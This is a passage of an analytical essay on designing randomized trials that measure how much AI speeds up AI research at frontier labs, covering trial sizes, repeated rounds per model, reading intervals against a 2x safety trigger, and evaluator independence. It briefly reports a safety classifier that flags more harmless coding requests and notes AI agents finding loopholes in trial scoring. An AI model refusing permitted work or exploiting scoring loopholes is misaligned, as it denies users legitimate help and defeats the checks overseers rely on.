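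Self-reports conflict with the trials more sharply. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down on average. Developers' attachment to a tool is also weak evidence that it speeds them up. Kwa cites their refusal to work without AI as a sign that the gain is real, but most developers in that trial kept using Cursor despite the slowdown.

Kwa's estimate and METR's are consistent under Greenblatt's formula, but the agreement depends on the formula's exponent of 0.55. With that exponent, an AI-attributable speedup of 1.7x in research corresponds to researchers working about 2.6 times as fast, close to Kwa's 2.5x. With an exponent of 0.4, the same 1.7x would require researchers to work 3.8 times as fast.

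A small trial on the pattern of METR's first one could calibrate a lab's surveys. Dividing an engineer's forecast without AI by the forecast with AI gives a predicted speedup S for each task, and the lab can then fit

log T = α + δ·log F + γ·log S + (β₀ + β₁·log S)·AI

As before, T is the actual time, F is the forecast without AI, and AI is 1 if the engineer may use it and 0 otherwise. β₁ measures how closely the real gain follows the predicted one. If the predictions are right on average, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is −1. If they contain no information about where AI helps, β₁ is 0. The trial's estimate of the speedup on a task with predicted speedup S is e^(−β₀) × S^(−β₁).

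Suppose the trial finds β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = −0.6.

| Speedup engineers predict | Speedup according to the trial |
|---|---|
| 1x | 0.90x |
| 2x | 1.37x |
| 4x | 2.08x |
| 12x | 4.02x |

Here engineers rank their tasks correctly but exaggerate more as the predicted gain grows, so dividing every answer by one constant would be wrong. The last row is risky if few tasks in the trial had predictions near 12x, because it extends the pattern beyond the data. The survey should also ask about individual tasks in the same words the trial used, since a correction for task forecasts may not apply to a question about someone's whole job.

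This takes more tasks than estimating an average speedup. If tasks are split evenly, times scatter as much as in METR's first trial, and predicted speedups vary about as much as the times do, the interval for β₁ is about ±0.28 with 200 tasks and about ±0.55 with 50. In this example, the wider interval would be compatible with both perfect and almost useless predictions. A lab that can run only 50 tasks should estimate a single average correction and treat it as rough.

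The correction also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 6x, then about 12x a few months later with a new model. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the exaggeration cancels and the new model made them twice as productive as the old one did. With β₁ = −0.6, the true ratio would be 2^0.6, or about 1.5x.

The same trial can help interpret code counts if the lab records how many lines each finished task added in each arm. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by METR's interval for wordiness, 1.22 to 2.57, leaves an increase of 3.1x to 6.6x. Kwa's formula at s = 1 then gives an uplift between 1.8x and 2.6x, so uncertainty about wordiness alone leaves open whether researchers passed 2x. Measuring wordiness on Anthropic's own staff, with current models, would narrow that range. To find out how much of the new code is barely useful, the lab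 could draw a random sample of merged changes and ask engineers from other teams which ones they would have bothered to write by hand.

A trial can test METR's guess that AI caused most of the speedup in progress, but not its estimate that the speedup was 1.9x. If researchers worked 2.5 times as fast on a representative set of tasks, Greenblatt's formula would give a research speedup of about 1.7x, which matches METR's guess. If they worked only 1.2 times as fast, the formula would give 1.1x, which is too little to match that guess unless agents working without people supplied most of the gain.

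## Repeating the trial for each new model

According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 in the week of June 9. By September 2, Ruby on Rails (2026), an open-source web-framework project, had published test results for Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were each the newest version for ten to twelve weeks. If a lab had started an eight-week trial the day Fable 5 came out, then waited another eight weeks for hidden faults in the work to appear, it would have had its result at the end of September, about four weeks after Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as the newest version.

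A lab's own staff get new models even more often. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so its researchers may have had a new one roughly every six weeks.

### How a result goes out of date

A biology trial in the summer of 2025 had the same problem. The research group Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group with language models and a group with only the internet, and had them do basic laboratory work for eight weeks. One of the organisers writes, in a set of lessons that METR published, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Four people had spent more than a year preparing and running it.

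Repeating a benchmark costs almost nothing compared with repeating a trial. Ruby on Rails reran all 63 attempts for $3.31 when one model in its tests came out under a new name. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a team didn't try some other model, but that an uplift study is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run" because each run needs new participants.

A trial's result can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its June shutdown with a new safety classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests than before and passes blocked ones to Opus 4.8. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the re-released model scores 54.8% on the company's coding benchmark, down from 65.5% in June. The June score had a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance may explain some of the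 drop. Still, a trial that ran both before and after the shutdown would have averaged two different treatments. Settings can also affect results. thezvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can pay double to get the model's output 2.5 times as fast, which would change clock time in a trial without any change to the model.

The way people use models also changes. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could read images and this might have helped them troubleshoot experiments. The same people might do better with the same model six months later. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often confuse how well people use a model today with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A trial run in a model's first weeks measures only how well people use it at that point.

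The biology trial's organiser proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to assess the models released in between. This schedule relies on companies being able to reverse their decisions, for instance by tightening a released model's safeguards after a bad result. Withdrawing a model from a lab's staff wouldn't undo the research they had already done with it. And if progress is running at twice its old rate, six months between trials covers a year of progress at the old rate. Twice a year therefore looks like a minimum for trials of AI research speedup.

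### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks depends mostly on how small a speedup the lab wants to detect:

n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time within each arm, and d is the logarithm of the speedup. Each arm's average log time has variance s²/n, so the difference between the arms has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

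METR's first trial had an s of about 0.6 after adjusting for developers' forecasts. Research tasks are probably harder to forecast, so 0.8 is a reasonable assumption until a lab has measured its own s.

| Goal | Tasks per arm, s = 0.6 | Tasks per arm, s = 0.8 | Tasks per arm, s = 1.0 | Pay at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 2x speedup | 12 | 21 | 33 | $12,600 |
| Detect a 1.2x speedup | 170 | 302 | 472 | $181,200 |
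| Tell 1.8x from 2x | 509 | 905 | 1,413 | $543,000 |

The last column assumes two arms, two hours a task and $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial. In the last row, d is only 0.105, the logarithm of 2 ÷ 1.8. Detecting a large speedup costs little, but determining which side of a threshold a speedup is on costs a lot when it is close to the line.

### What else the trial costs

Staff pay overstates some of a trial's costs and leaves out others. If the tasks are real work that somebody had to do anyway, the lab loses only the extra time in the AI-free arm. If each task takes two hours by hand and one with AI, the 21 unaided tasks take 21 extra hours, which cost $3,150 at $150 an hour. In a fixed-task trial, the lab loses all the hours because it discards everyone's work. An hour may be worth far more than $150 if a training run is stalled until the engineer fixes something.

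OpenAI's median researcher uses about $300 of AI an hour at list prices. At that rate, the 21 tasks in the AI arm would use $12,600 of AI, as much as the pay for both arms. Experiments can cost far more. A two-hour test run on 1,000 chips, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, costs $6,000, or 20 times the pay for the task. The lab should charge the trial only for chip time that ordinary work would not have used.

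Organising the trial may be the hardest part. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, but its organiser thinks the shortage of people who can run such studies well is a bigger obstacle than money.

The forum proposal to time engineers with the latest AI on about 50 set tasks would cost roughly $10,000 per model, mostly for 50 hours of pay. The proposal allows for two or three engineers per task, which would multiply the cost, and says the price could be perhaps ten times higher if the participants are experts in a field such as AI research. The cost is low because the times without AI are estimated, not measured. Even if every estimate were exactly right, a measured 2x speedup would still have an interval of about 1.6x to 2.5x from chance alone, at s = 0.8.

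### Spending less on each round

A lab can recruit a standing panel and use it for every round. The biology trial's organiser says most of the costs were fixed, and that adding another AI model was straightforward once the participants were in place. Comparing two models with unaided work takes 1,208 tasks in two separate trials, each able to detect a 1.2x speedup, but 906 in a single trial where both models share the AI-free arm. The organiser also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when a lab needs constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models come out. Panel members will get used to being timed and may stop resembling their colleagues, so the lab should replace some of them regularly.

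A lab can also spread the work of preparing tasks over many rounds. It could build a reserve of several hundred tasks at once and draw a random set each time, so that no round gets unusually easy ones. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw "huge economies of scale" in task libraries that several organisations share, but a task shared among AI labs is more likely to end up in somebody's training data. A private reserve is safer, though the lab would still have to keep the logs of each round out of its own training runs. It would also have to keep adding harder tasks, because one that took an afternoon in January may take a single prompt by November.

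One interviewee suggested piloting a trial with AI agents before running it with people. An agent can find a broken test or a loophole in the scoring overnight, at little cost, but it can't show whether engineers will find the instructions confusing.

The lab can also pool unaided tasks from earlier rounds with the current ones. With 150 tasks in each arm, adding the last round's 150 unaided tasks narrows the interval by about 13%. But pooling assumes that unaided work takes as long as it did six months ago. If engineers have become 15% slower without AI, the pooled estimate will understate the current speedup by about 7%. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem, because gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large change in what AI contributes. Pooling carries this risk, so the lab should publish the unpooled estimate as its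 main result.

### Linking one comparison to the next

The way to repeat the trial that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model with the last one, without an AI-free arm, as in METR's November pilot. Multiplying the speedups from successive trials gives the total speedup across models. If people work 1.8x as fast with the second model as with the first, and 1.3x as fast with the third as with the second, they work 1.8 × 1.3 = 2.34x as fast with the third as with the first.

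Errors build up along the chain. With 100 tasks per arm and s = 0.8, each link has a standard error of 0.113 on the logarithmic scale. The variances of independent errors add, so two links together have a standard error of √2 × 0.113, or 0.16.

| Comparison | Speedup | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second model against first | 1.8x | 1.44x to 2.25x |
| Third model against second | 1.3x | 1.04x to 1.62x |
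| Third model against first, linked | 2.34x | 1.71x to 3.20x |

A bias in every round grows faster than chance error because it doesn't cancel. If engineers have forgotten how to work with the older model and this exaggerates each link by 10%, the estimate from a chain of four links is 46% too high. A direct comparison between the newest model and the first one would reveal the bias, so the lab should keep an old model running and include it as a third arm once a year.

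Tasks also change along the chain. The first link describes the work people did in spring and the second the work they did in autumn, so their product doesn't describe either season's work. Statistical offices have the same problem when they link price indexes whose shopping baskets change from year to year.

Even a perfect chain of model-to-model speedups has no AI-free baseline. A lab with a 2x trigger therefore also needs at least an occasional AI-free arm to measure where the chain starts.

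### One programme a lab could run

The following programme uses a short AI-free trial twice a year and a less demanding comparison for each new model in between. The sizes are for a lab that can find 50 participants.

| Part | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| Participants | Draws 50 engineers and researchers at random from each main kind of work, allows opt-outs and replaces a third of the panel every six months |
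| AI-free round | Gives each person six real jobs from their team's queue, three with AI and three without, every January and July |
| New-model round | Gives each person four reserve tasks, two with the new model and two with the last one, up to four times a year |
| Outcome | Counts everyone's active hours, including review and rework, until a reviewer who doesn't know the arm accepts the work |
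| Analysis | Compares log times, adjusts for forecasts made before the coin flip and keeps every task in its assigned arm |

In the AI-free round, staff in the "with AI" arm should use whatever tools they normally use. According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for harder ones, so a trial restricted to the newest model would test a way of working that few people follow. The new-model round needs fixed model versions and speed settings. Each of its 50 reserve tasks can go to four people, two with each model, so both arms get equally difficult tasks.

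The new-model round has 100 tasks per arm, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a speedup of about 1.4x over the last model. Because the lab doesn't use the results, it might be able to run this round during a waiting period such as Anthropic's new 14-day one, depending on how the company interprets that rule.

Six rounds a year would take each participant 56 hours, or seven working days. At $150 an hour, that time would cost the lab $420,000 for the whole panel. AI usage at OpenAI's median rate would add $660,000 at list prices, though some of that usage would have happened anyway. The total is about $1.1 million before the organisers' salaries, which is less than the biology trial cost.

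The lab has to write down the analysis before the first coin flip, including which tasks it will exclude, how it will handle unfinished work and which average it will report. Bot Mutiny describes alternative analyses of Anthropic's acceleration that fell on both sides of 2x, so anyone free to choose the analysis afterwards could have reported a result above or below 2x. The main estimate here uses logarithms because a ratio of total hours would be noisy with 300 tasks, but the lab should publish that ratio as well. It should also compute the interval by resampling people rather than individual tasks, since AI may help some people much more than others.

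The organisers should also collect forecasts of the result in advance. In the biology trial, forecasts showed that most experts had expected a larger effect, so nobody could claim afterwards that the result was obvious. METR's report on Anthropic would also have benefited from advance forecasts. thezvi found the acceleration unsurprising, but says that METR's own team had not expected much.

### Reading the interval against a 2x trigger

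Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work twice as fast speed up research by only about 1.5x if computing power stays the same. A 2x trigger on tasks therefore works best as an early warning that the lab adopts for itself.

With 150 tasks per arm, the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.2 to the estimate multiplied by 1.2. The lab could act on this interval as follows.

| Estimate | 95% interval | Action |
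|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.17x to 1.68x | Wait for the next round |
| 1.8x | 1.50x to 2.16x | Start preparing the safeguards and repeat the round within six weeks |
| 2.6x | 2.17x to 3.12x | Treat the trigger as met |

In the middle case, the lab pools the repeat with the original round, which gives 300 tasks per arm. If the new interval still includes 2x, the lab treats the trigger as met rather than collecting more data until it gets the result it wants.

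If task times vary as assumed, a lab following this rule would wrongly clear a true 2x speedup about 4% of the time and correctly clear a true 1.5x more than 99% of the time. A true 1.8x, however, would count as 2x about 60% of the time. That is a high rate of false alarms, and a lab would need more tasks to lower it. But a false alarm at 1.8x mostly means taking precautions one or two models early. The biology trial's organiser similarly argues that misuse safeguards should be ready before a trial finds that a company needs them, since they can take teams of engineers months to build.

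### The incentive to find a low number

Crossing a threshold creates work for a lab, such as the steps against model theft that Rodriguez lists among Anthropic's plans. The lab therefore has a reason to prefer a measured speedup of 1.8x to one of 2.1x.

A lab could understate its speedup without falsifying anything. Suppose it runs a trial with 21 tasks per arm and measures a speedup of 1.5x, with a confidence interval of 0.92x to 2.43x. It could truthfully announce that it found no statistically significant speedup, although its data are also compatible with more than 2x. The rule above uses the upper end of the interval so that a small trial makes it harder for the lab to show that its speedup is low. Other choices can also quietly lower the measured speedup, such as letting the no-AI arm use an AI-powered code search or leaving out the teams that depend most on agents.

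Wording can matter a lot near a threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated with more certainty than the private version that the speedup was below 2x. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL reports that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Labs also have incentives to report large speedups. A company that sells coding agents benefits from reports that they make its own engineers much faster, and so does a company about to offer shares to the public. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, when it could have kept arguing about the estimate. So there's no good reason to assume that a lab's own figure is always too low, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular figure is too high or too low unless somebody independent made the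 choices that affect it.

Independent readers can also disagree. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, days after the company said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. A written rule for interpreting the interval would leave much less room for this kind of dispute, though it would not settle whether 2x is the right threshold.

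### Who runs the trial and what they may publish

An outside evaluator should hold the random assignments, receive the raw times directly from the lab's systems and run the analysis. The lab would supply the staff, tasks and reviewers. This is modest work compared with existing assessments. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who collected data for it. Each AI-free round in the programme above takes 600 hours of participants' time, and the evaluator's work should shrink once the software exists. Anthropic has promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and they would be well placed to fill this role.

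The evaluator's publication rights matter as much as its access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions, but readers have only their word for this, and a vetoed review would presumably never have become public. The terms for the acceleration assessment were better because METR could disclose the redactions, but the redactions to the report of about 100 pages were extensive.

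A trial would be easier to publish than that assessment. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish worries about giving other developers a roadmap, but that worry hardly applies to a headline figure. Other developers would learn very little about how a lab trains its models from a speedup of 1.8x with its interval, the number of tasks and the number of people who opted out. They could learn more from results broken down by type of task, such as that agents are ten times as fast at one job. The lab could reasonably withhold that breakdown and the task descriptions from the public version.

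Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend tiered reports for such cases, with more detail for a smaller audience under controlled access. A lab could publish the protocol, the headline result and every departure from the plan, and give the full data to a government AI institute. One interviewee said contracts can guarantee researchers the right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues add that researchers who depend on a developer may be in a weak position to negotiate such a contract. METR takes no payment but still needs the companies it assesses to give it access. The biology trial's organiser suggests paying for trials from a pool that several companies contribute to, which would make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them for money, though not for access.

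The contract should give the lab a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request redactions, but no power to block publication of the headline result. The evaluator should also register each trial publicly before it starts, with the planned number of tasks and the date the result is due. If a lab cancelled a trial because the early numbers looked bad, anyone checking the register would notice that the result was missing.
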